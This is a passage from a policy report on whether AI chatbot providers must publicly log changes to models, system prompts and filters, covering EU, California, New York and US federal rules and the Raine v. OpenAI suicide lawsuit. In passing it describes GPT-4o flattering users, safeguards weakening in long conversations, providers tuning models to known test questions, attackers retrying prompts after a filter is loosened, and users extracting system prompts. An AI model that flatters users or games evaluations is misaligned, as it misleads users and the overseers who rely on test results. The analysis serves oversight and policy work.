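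Article 53 does not define which changes require an update. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply that the Commission published in July 2025, is a little more specific. Companies that sign the Code will update their documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including for new versions of the same model, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. They will keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market, but do not have to keep earlier versions of the model. In 2030, a regulator investigating an answer from 2026 could therefore read the provider's description of the model but might be unable to query the model itself. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice* notes that the Code only encourages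 providers to make some of the information public.

Providers have further duties for models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under the Code's safety chapter, they must send the AI Office an updated risk report if they have reason to think their earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have changed what it can do. Each update includes a changelog with reasons, a version number and a date. The changelog records changes to the risk report rather than the chatbot, and providers publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so neither has made the transparency chapter's 10-year promise.

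Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. The threshold also does not apply when OpenAI or Google retrains its own model, because the guidelines treat such training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold does not cover many of the changes companies make around a model.

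Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office would be able to enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market.

The EU's Digital Content Directive, a consumer law older than the AI Act, may require companies to disclose more changes than that act does. Under Article 19, a company that changes a digital service beyond what is necessary to keep it in line with the contract must tell its customers clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for them, the company must tell them in advance, and they can cancel within 30 days unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The directive does not require a public record, and it is unclear whether a change in a chatbot's answers, rather than its features, would count.

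### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a report on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A model card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

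The legislature did not define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore use different definitions, and smaller developers do not have to explain theirs.

Even when a developer has to publish a report, the report doesn't have to describe what changed. The basic report covers the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could therefore retrain a model in a way that makes it much more flattering and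 publish a complete report that doesn't mention the change.

California requires more when companies change their own safety rules. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to keep the old framework or old model reports online. If it redacts part of a document, it must keep the full text for five years.

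New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a reporting duty nearly identical to California's. Large developers must also file a statement with the state and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a new version of a model would not require a new statement. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to carry out the law, and these could clarify when a modification is substantial.

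Companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A firm that runs a medical chatbot on one of OpenAI's models could therefore rewrite its system prompt without filing or publishing anything under that law.

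Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report that California's approach has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. They write that California must decide early how detailed companies' frameworks should be. A more detailed company framework could, for example, state whether a change of tone or a new refusal counts as substantial.

### US federal government

Federal agencies can get much more information than the public, because they are customers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies buying language models to request the developer's usage policy, a model card or similar document, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that are untruthful or politically biased. An agency that needs more can ask about the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters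 block, and any changes a reseller has made. The memo suggests that agencies may need these extra details for chatbots that serve the public.

The memo addresses changes after purchase only in a footnote, which advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. Each agency therefore decides in its contracts which changes its vendors must report. The memo does not require anyone to publish the disclosures or keep old versions of them. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

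These rules would have been little help to reporters who asked why America.gov stopped answering political questions. If Google or xAI had changed something, its contract might have required it to tell the General Services Administration. If federal staff added the restriction themselves, the vendors had nothing to report, and the memo does not require an agency to tell the public about its own edits.

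One provision gives vendors a reason to show users a politically slanted system prompt. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

Lawfare fairly criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves, since it does not require independent tests. Lawfare also said the memo gives existing contracts "a free pass", which is too strong. The memo says agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend a contract. A long contract could still run for years without the new terms.

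Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to report updates to a model already in use. A retrained model that kept its name might need a new test or approval, but only if the final law treated it as a new model.

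### An edited prompt and a small retraining

Suppose a provider adds "Do not discuss past elections" to a chatbot's system prompt. A month later, it trains the model for a few more days on users' ratings and releases the result under the same name. The current rules would apply roughly as follows:

| Rule | Edited system prompt | Small retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the Code's transparency chapter | Usually nothing, because the documentation describes the model | Updated documentation if the change is "relevant", for authorities and business customers |
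| EU Code's safety chapter | Nothing, unless it undermines the case that the model is safe | An updated report to the AI Office, on the same condition |
| EU Digital Content Directive | Possibly a notice to customers | Possibly a notice to customers |
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly nothing | A public report if the developer considers the change substantial |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost certainly nothing | As in California, unless the state adopts its own definition |
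| Federal purchasing memo | A notice to the agency, if the contract requires one | A notice to the agency, if the contract requires one |

None of these rules clearly requires the provider to publish the prompt edit, even though it could stop millions of people from getting an answer about an election. The retraining might lead to a public report in California, but the company would decide that under its own criteria. A company that expects only a subtle change, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would probably conclude that the modification is not substantial.

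### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
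| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move further than a set limit, or the model follows formatting instructions less reliably | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer | Log a notice within a fixed period |

The new line about elections would set off the component trigger as soon as the provider added it, even if nobody had measured its effect. If the line caused many more refusals on the safety test, the provider would also have to repeat the evaluation.

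The small retraining could go unreported. Model weights are not on the list of components, so the provider would have to report new weights only if the tests showed a large enough shift. The capability trigger might have missed GPT-4o's flattery, as OpenAI's standard tests did, and the drift trigger would have caught it only if some of the prompts came from users seeking approval for bad ideas. If weights were added to the list, the provider would have to log every retraining regardless of its test results.

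Providers can also game thresholds by tuning a new version to test questions they know. Abraham and Bucknall reply that rotating the questions or keeping them secret would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The component trigger is harder to game because it has no threshold. To avoid disclosure, a provider would have to hide the edit, which is riskier than tuning a model to a test, at least if inspectors can see the provider's internal records.

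Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They do not specify how large a shift should count or which behaviors matter most, and regulators would have to decide both before the first two triggers could work. They pair the triggers with their safe harbor for good-faith testing.

### Medical software and cars

Companies in some other industries already have to manage and report changes to their software. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for AI software that improves through retraining, so a 2022 law lets the manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the planned changes, explains how the manufacturer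 will test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan.

For example, a company whose program looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95% of the cases in a fixed test. If a new version found only 93%, the company could not release it under the plan. The company would need a new review to have the program look for cancer as well. The FDA publishes summaries of many authorizations and recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labeling which planned changes they have made. Manufacturers keep the detailed records of each version themselves, and FDA inspectors can examine them.

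For vehicles, the EU, Japan and several other countries apply UN Regulation No. 156, though the United States does not. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer must show that it can identify every version of the software that affects regulated features, such as braking. It must keep a register of this software before and after each update, with version numbers and data for checking that the files are intact. The register is open to authorities but not to the public. If an update might affect an approved feature, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. Before a wireless update, it must also tell the vehicle's user what the update is for and which functions will change.

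This kind of register would suit the parts of a chatbot that the provider controls. The provider could log the old and new versions of its system prompt, filters and weights, and tell users about any change it expects them to notice. An FDA-style plan could cover routine retraining, so regulators would not have to review every update.

But the comparison fails in several ways. An X-ray program has one task, and doctors can establish which answers are right, so its maker can set a pass mark in advance. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and no pass mark for medical questions would have stopped GPT-4o from praising its users' bad ideas.

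The FDA and vehicle authorities also have more leverage, because a company cannot sell the product without their approval, and they can judge later changes against the approved version. California's law requires a report but no approval. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

A car's software also stays the same between updates, whereas a chatbot's configuration changes constantly. Ristea and Mavroudis found dozens of system fingerprints for a single model name, and a separate public notice for each new one would make the important changes hard to find. A law would therefore have to focus on deliberate edits and on faults that the provider discovers.

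Finally, the vehicle rules apply only to software behind regulated features. A carmaker can redesign the music player without asking the approval authority. Lawmakers have no comparable list of regulated features for chatbots. To limit disclosure to the most important changes, they would first have to decide which subjects to cover, such as voting, medicine or self-harm. A single change to the system prompt could affect all of them.

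## What would a public record be used for, and what would it cost?

A law requiring providers to log their changes would be justified only if people used the log. Lawyers, reporters, researchers and software developers already use the partial records that providers publish. A fuller record would cost providers money and could expose them to attackers, rivals and lawsuits, though they could reduce some of these burdens by publishing later or in less detail.

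### Courts and injured users

In a lawsuit over a chatbot's answers, the court may need to know what the provider had set the chatbot to do on a particular day. The clearest example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, which they filed on 22 October according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), they rely on three dated versions of OpenAI's rules for its models:

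| Version | What the rules contained | How the Raines read it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Self-harm content should get "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | The assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" | ChatGPT had to keep talking |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is not on the list of disallowed content and comes under "Take extra care in risky situations" | OpenAI no longer prohibited the subject |

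The Raines claim that OpenAI loosened the rules to keep users engaged. They say Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. Jay Edelson, one of their lawyers, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision".

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed to terms of use that forbid asking for advice about self-harm. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company said GPT-4o had passed mental health testing before release. OpenAI also invoked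 Section 230, a law that has largely shielded US tech platforms from lawsuits. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, Edelson objected that OpenAI had ignored the two changes to its Model Spec.

The old documents support the parents' account only in part. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not include all discussion of suicide. Under both editions of the Model Spec, the assistant was supposed to offer crisis resources and not encourage or enable self-harm. Some of the answers quoted by the Raines broke that rule, so the Spec alone cannot show how GPT-4o behaved. Their lawyers also write that the new Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT, but a new edition does not change the chatbot until OpenAI trains a model on it or edits a prompt or filter. Adam might also have written more because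 his distress was growing.

A fuller record would identify the snapshot, system prompt and filters in use on 11 April 2025, and show how ChatGPT had answered people in crisis before and after February. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. A log of filter settings would show whether OpenAI had ever set the system to do more than flag messages. Dates can also rule out a cause, as with the notoriously flattering version of GPT-4o, which cannot have contributed to Adam's death because OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April, after he died.

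The Raines also use an old test score. According to their complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% in one self-harm category when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI used longer conversations for its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A record based only on single-question tests could therefore have listed GPT-4o as safe in that category.

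Other plaintiffs have also compared versions. According to PPC Land, Florida noted in its June 2026 complaint against OpenAI that the company had once described ChatGPT's memory as making it "more helpful as you chat" and later changed the wording. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly over safety claims that the states call unfounded. These cases depend partly on what OpenAI told the public and when. A California court has grouped many private lawsuits, including *Raine*, into one proceeding (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The plaintiffs used ChatGPT at different times, so one dated record could serve many of them, as well as OpenAI.

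### Reporters and researchers

Reporters could show that America.gov had begun refusing political questions, but not whether anyone had ordered the change. If a public log had shown a new rule, they could have asked about that specific edit, and the White House could not have answered merely that the site "will continue to be updated". The rule alone would not have proved political pressure, because a nervous engineer might have added it without being asked. If the log had shown no edit, reporters would have had reason to look for a technical cause.

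Reporters and other readers already use partial records in this way. In July 2025, they found the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's published prompt, although xAI later blamed other instructions for Grok's behavior. The Tow Center's saved copy of Grokipedia's edits revealed errors in the site's log.

Researchers need old versions to repeat a study. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish settings that make answers more consistent, such as a fixed seed, from *reproducible replay*, which also requires the same snapshot to remain available. Without the snapshot, researchers can still reanalyze saved answers. Eyuboglu and colleagues used History of APIs, a database of image services' output from 2020 and 2022, to examine three updates to those services. They could look for patterns nobody had thought of in 2020, such as worse results on black-and-white photographs, but they could not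 submit new images to the 2020 versions.

### Businesses that build on a model

Eyuboglu and colleagues also interviewed eight people about model updates. Five developed models that other teams or companies used, and three built software on such models. Only two of the eight worked with text generators, so the interviews apply less directly to chatbots.

All five developers said they typically told users about updates, but two suggested some changes went out without notice. A product manager explained that a small optimization might get less of a notice than a new ability. Developers rarely reported what had become worse, and a data scientist said their company did not report on kinds of data it had not examined. The product manager added that paying customers might receive more detailed figures under a nondisclosure agreement. Some companies therefore already produce part of what a public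 record would contain, but limit who can see it.

The customers found these notices vague, and one was annoyed at not getting an email about a new version. They could have run their own tests after every update, but an engineer at a small company called this ideal and expensive. Another customer thought any serious team would keep its own test data, while a third said their project had none.

All eight people shown a prototype list of changes said that such a list could lead them to reject an update. Google's image service, for example, improved on average, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. A company using it to label street scenes would have wanted to keep the old version, though the product manager doubted that developers would be able to offer old versions.

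Eight interviews are not much evidence, and the researchers were demonstrating their own tool, which may have encouraged polite answers. Seven of the eight interviewees also wanted to upload their own data, so a public record would not replace a company's own tests. But a company could use the record to decide when to run those tests and where to look first.

A business that rents a model from a hosting company has to keep track of that company's changes as well. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts on four transparency criteria. Six met three of them and Fireworks AI met two. The hosts' main weakness was incomplete disclosure of changes such as quantization and new versions from the original developer.

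### Users whose answer was later corrected

Someone who got wrong voting advice from Copilot in October 2026 could use a record to find out whether Microsoft had since corrected it. A parent who got a medicine dose from Claude could learn that Anthropic later told the chatbot not to give doses from memory. These uses are plausible, but nobody has shown that ordinary users would look up old answers, and most people who got a wrong answer have no reason to suspect it.

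Providers could reach more of these people by searching saved conversations for the faulty answer and notifying the users who received it. This would help people who never read a log, but the company would have to search private conversations about health or politics. Correcting the model may not be enough either. OpenAI tells users that earlier conversations can carry over to newer models as background, so a new model could in principle repeat an old mistake from them.

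### Testing and urgent fixes

Providers have given few detailed reasons for not publishing more. OpenAI says that it regularly updates ChatGPT and retires older models so it can focus on "the most helpful experiences for everyone". It did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. One developer whom Eyuboglu and colleagues interviewed said that a notice would be easy to write for a single customer whose needs the company knew, but that the company had a wide range of customers. This is a fair objection to sending everyone a longer email, but it is less convincing against a searchable record, in which customers can look for their own subjects.

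A large provider could afford the tests. If a comparison on 1,000 questions costs about $1,000, a company that made one deliberate change a day would spend $365,000 a year. Staff would also have to check the categories and write the entries, which could cost more than the tests. For a startup, even the tests might be a serious expense. Regulators could exempt small providers, but readers would then know less about those companies' chatbots. Regulators could also let large providers test minor changes in batches, but readers could not always tell which change in a batch had altered an answer.

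A duty to test before every change could also delay an urgent fix. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce flattery, required tests would have left users with the flattering version for longer. The best rule would let providers fix the problem first and publish afterward. They could write a short entry with the date and the component in minutes, and add test results later. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger works this way.

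A short deadline for the full explanation could also lead providers to publish wrong ones. Anthropic needed about six weeks to explain the faults that affected Claude in August 2025, and anything it published in the first week would probably have been wrong. Providers should therefore be able to add to an entry, as long as readers can still see the original. The danger that disclosure would delay changes has been argued but not observed, since providers currently make changes first and disclose them later, if at all.

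### Attackers and rivals

Suppose a provider loosens a filter on biology questions because it was blocking students' homework, and logs the change. People who want help with a dangerous experiment would then know to retry prompts that had failed.

An entry about a *tightened* filter is usually less dangerous. When a company publishes a security fix for ordinary software, attackers can compare the old and new code, find the flaw, and attack people who have not installed the fix. A chatbot provider can avoid this by replacing the old version for everyone at once. The exception is an old snapshot that customers can still reach through the API or a hosting company, because the entry would tell attackers which version to use.

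Attackers can look for changes without a public record by submitting the same forbidden request to a chatbot every day, and outside researchers have shown that repeated tests cost little. Keeping a change secret therefore mostly delays determined attackers, though the delay may give a provider time to notice a mistake. No one seems to have measured how much a public entry would help attackers.

Rivals could also learn from a detailed log. Routing rules may show how a provider saves money, and frequent retraining on medical questions may reveal an unannounced product. When Chauvin and colleagues asked hosting companies about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. The case for keeping system prompts secret is weaker. Anthropic publishes many of its own and continues to compete, and users often get chatbots to reveal their instructions. Publishing test answers would reveal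 even less, because a rival can put the same questions to the chatbot. A provider could reasonably withhold its training methods and exact routing rules but disclose when they changed.

### Lawsuits and the rule on later repairs

*Raine* shows that a published history can help people sue the company that published it. The family could compare editions of the Model Spec because OpenAI had kept the old ones online. A provider that published no rules, or deleted them, would have given the family's lawyers less material at the start of the case.

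US law gives companies some protection when they fix a problem after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies do not avoid repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. A court may still allow the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

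For example, suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice in May and the provider adds a filter in June. In a federal court, the user could not present the June filter as proof that the May version was defective. Several limits make the rule less useful to a provider with a public log:

- It protects repairs, not loosened safeguards. The Model Spec changes in *Raine* also came before Adam's death, so OpenAI could not treat them as later repairs.
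- A repair is "later" only for people whom the chatbot had already harmed. Someone harmed in July could cite the June filter as evidence that the provider knew of the danger.
- State rules differ. California's version covers negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict liability, where the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. The Raines make both kinds of claim in a California court.
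- The rule restricts evidence at trial. It does not stop lawyers from reading a log to decide whom to sue.

In their complaint, the Raines already criticize safety measures OpenAI announced after they sued, including parental controls, which they call cosmetic. California's counterpart to Rule 407 might not keep evidence of such measures from the jury on the strict-liability claims.

Providers can answer some of these concerns by using the record in their own defense. It could show that a safeguard was active on the day in question, or that a chatbot's answers had not changed after a disputed edit. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint contained "selective portions" of Adam's chats and needed more context. The company submitted the full transcripts under seal because they contained sensitive evidence, and the family later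 chose to keep only part of them sealed. A complete history of the chatbot's settings would provide context without revealing anyone's conversations.

Plaintiffs can also demand internal records once a case is under way, so a provider that publishes nothing may only postpone disclosure. A more serious worry is that companies would write vaguer rules. OpenAI has continued to publish revisions of the Model Spec since the amended complaint, but outsiders cannot know what the company decided to leave out. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using log entries as proof of fault, which would encourage candid entries but make the record much less useful to injured users.

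### Tuned answers, disputes and long logs

If the questions are public, a provider can train its chatbot to do well on them without improving it elsewhere. It might do this unintentionally, because engineers tend to work on the scores that managers and journalists watch. The record would then show steady progress even though users saw little. The best remedy is to keep some questions secret. A large gap between the public and secret results would then suggest that the chatbot had been tuned to the public questions.

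Campaigners might contest every entry on a subject they care about. If a chatbot began answering fewer questions about abortion, one group could call the change a safety improvement and another could call it censorship. Such disputes already affect chatbots without a public record, as when Elon Musk promised to adjust Grok after it gave answers he disliked. The record's keepers can avoid some arguments by publishing counts and full answers without judging whether a change is good. They could then correct only checkable mistakes, such as a wrong date or an answer in the wrong category.

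The record's keepers would still have to choose the questions, and campaigners could object to those too. Borrowing topics from a polling organization, as AI Watchman did, at least makes it harder for keepers to pick subjects that suit their own views. They could also publish their rule for choosing questions before collecting answers.

A complete log might also be too long to read in full, since a single model name can have dozens of system fingerprints. Readers could use it as they use the history of a long Wikipedia article, by searching for one passage or comparing two dates. A pharmacist could follow only the entries labeled as medical. Automatic labels would miss some important changes, so the full log has to remain searchable.

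### Ways to lower the costs

Delayed publication would give providers time to deal with attackers. A company could announce at once that it had changed a filter and publish the details 90 days later. It could also publish a hash of the full entry on the first day, so readers could later check that nobody had rewritten it. But the mixed answers on America.gov lasted little more than a day, and voters who get wrong advice before an election cannot wait three months. A delay therefore suits the exact settings of a weapons filter better than it suits a new ban on political questions.

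Coarse entries reveal less to attackers and rivals. A laboratory that read "We changed a safety filter for biology" would know to run its tests again, but a court could not learn from that entry what the filter allowed. Entries that are too coarse are useless. Microsoft's notice about a 2022 update to its image service mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements", but Eyuboglu and colleagues found 14 groups of images on which accuracy had dropped significantly.

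Hidden, rotating questions make it harder for a provider to tune its chatbot to the test. The keeper could replace a quarter of the secret questions every three months and publish the old ones with their answers. Readers would have to trust the latest results until those questions were published, and each hidden question would have only a short history. Because the provider receives every question sent to its chatbot, testers would have to make their requests look like ordinary traffic to keep the set secret. That may conflict with a provider's rules on accounts.

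An independent keeper, such as a university or a nonprofit, would not be judging its own product. It could save answers without the provider's help but could not see prompts, filters or weights unless the provider supplied them. It would also need steady funding and permission to test, which many providers' terms of service do not clearly grant. Providers could deposit detailed logs with the keeper for later release, but the keeper would then become a target for hackers and for lawyers seeking evidence.

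### Three designs compared

A public record could take three main forms. A *component log* lists each deliberate change to the weights, prompt, filters and other parts. For a *release diff*, the provider publishes the old and new versions' answers to a set of questions with each release. An *independent archive* holds answers that an outside organization collects on a regular schedule. The tables compare their uses and costs, and the last column gives the evidence so far.

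| Use | Component log | Release diff | Independent archive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Shows the settings on a given date | Shows typical answers on tested subjects | Shows answers near the date, from a source outside the case | Observed: plaintiffs cite old rules and wording |
| Reporters | Shows a new rule, if the provider logs it | Misses edits between releases | Shows changed answers, if someone asked beforehand | Observed with partial records |
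| Researchers | Identifies the version | Provides results for one question set | Provides old answers to reanalyze | Observed with saved answers |
| Businesses | Tells them when to test | Suggests what to test | Gives a later, more general warning | Eight interviews |
| Users with corrected answers | Rarely helps | Helps if the set includes their question | Helps in the same way, with closer dates | Only argued |

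| Cost | Component log | Release diff | Independent archive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Almost none | Moderate, for the provider | Moderate and continuous, for the keeper | Observed in research projects |
| Delay to fixes | None if the entry can follow the fix | Serious if tests must come first | None | Only argued |
| Help to attackers | Greatest | Some | Some | Only argued |
| Loss of trade secrets | Greatest | Small | Small | Providers withhold details, but harm is only argued |
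| Lawsuits | High | High | Somewhat lower, since the provider writes no entries | Observed: *Raine* relies on published rules |
| Tuning to the questions | None | High if the questions are public | Lower if some are secret | Only argued for such a record |
| Disputes over entries | Few | Many | Many, mostly aimed at the keeper | Disputes over answers observed; a flood of them only argued |
| Too much to read | Severe | Moderate | Severe | Frequent changes observed; overloaded readers only argued |

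Each design would have captured different parts of the 2025 and 2026 incidents. For GPT-4o, a component log would have listed the three changes of April 2025, but not the model's flattery. A release diff would have shown the flattery only if its questions tested for it. An archive could have preserved the flattering answers after OpenAI withdrew the version, but only if it collected answers every few days. AI Watchman, which collects answers every two weeks, might have missed the episode entirely.

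A release diff would have contained nothing about the faults in Claude or the refusals on America.gov, because neither involved an announced new version. A component log could have listed Anthropic's traffic change of 29 August and any new rule on America.gov, but only if Anthropic and the site's operators had entered them. If an operator left out an edit, an hourly archive of answers might be the only evidence that something had changed.
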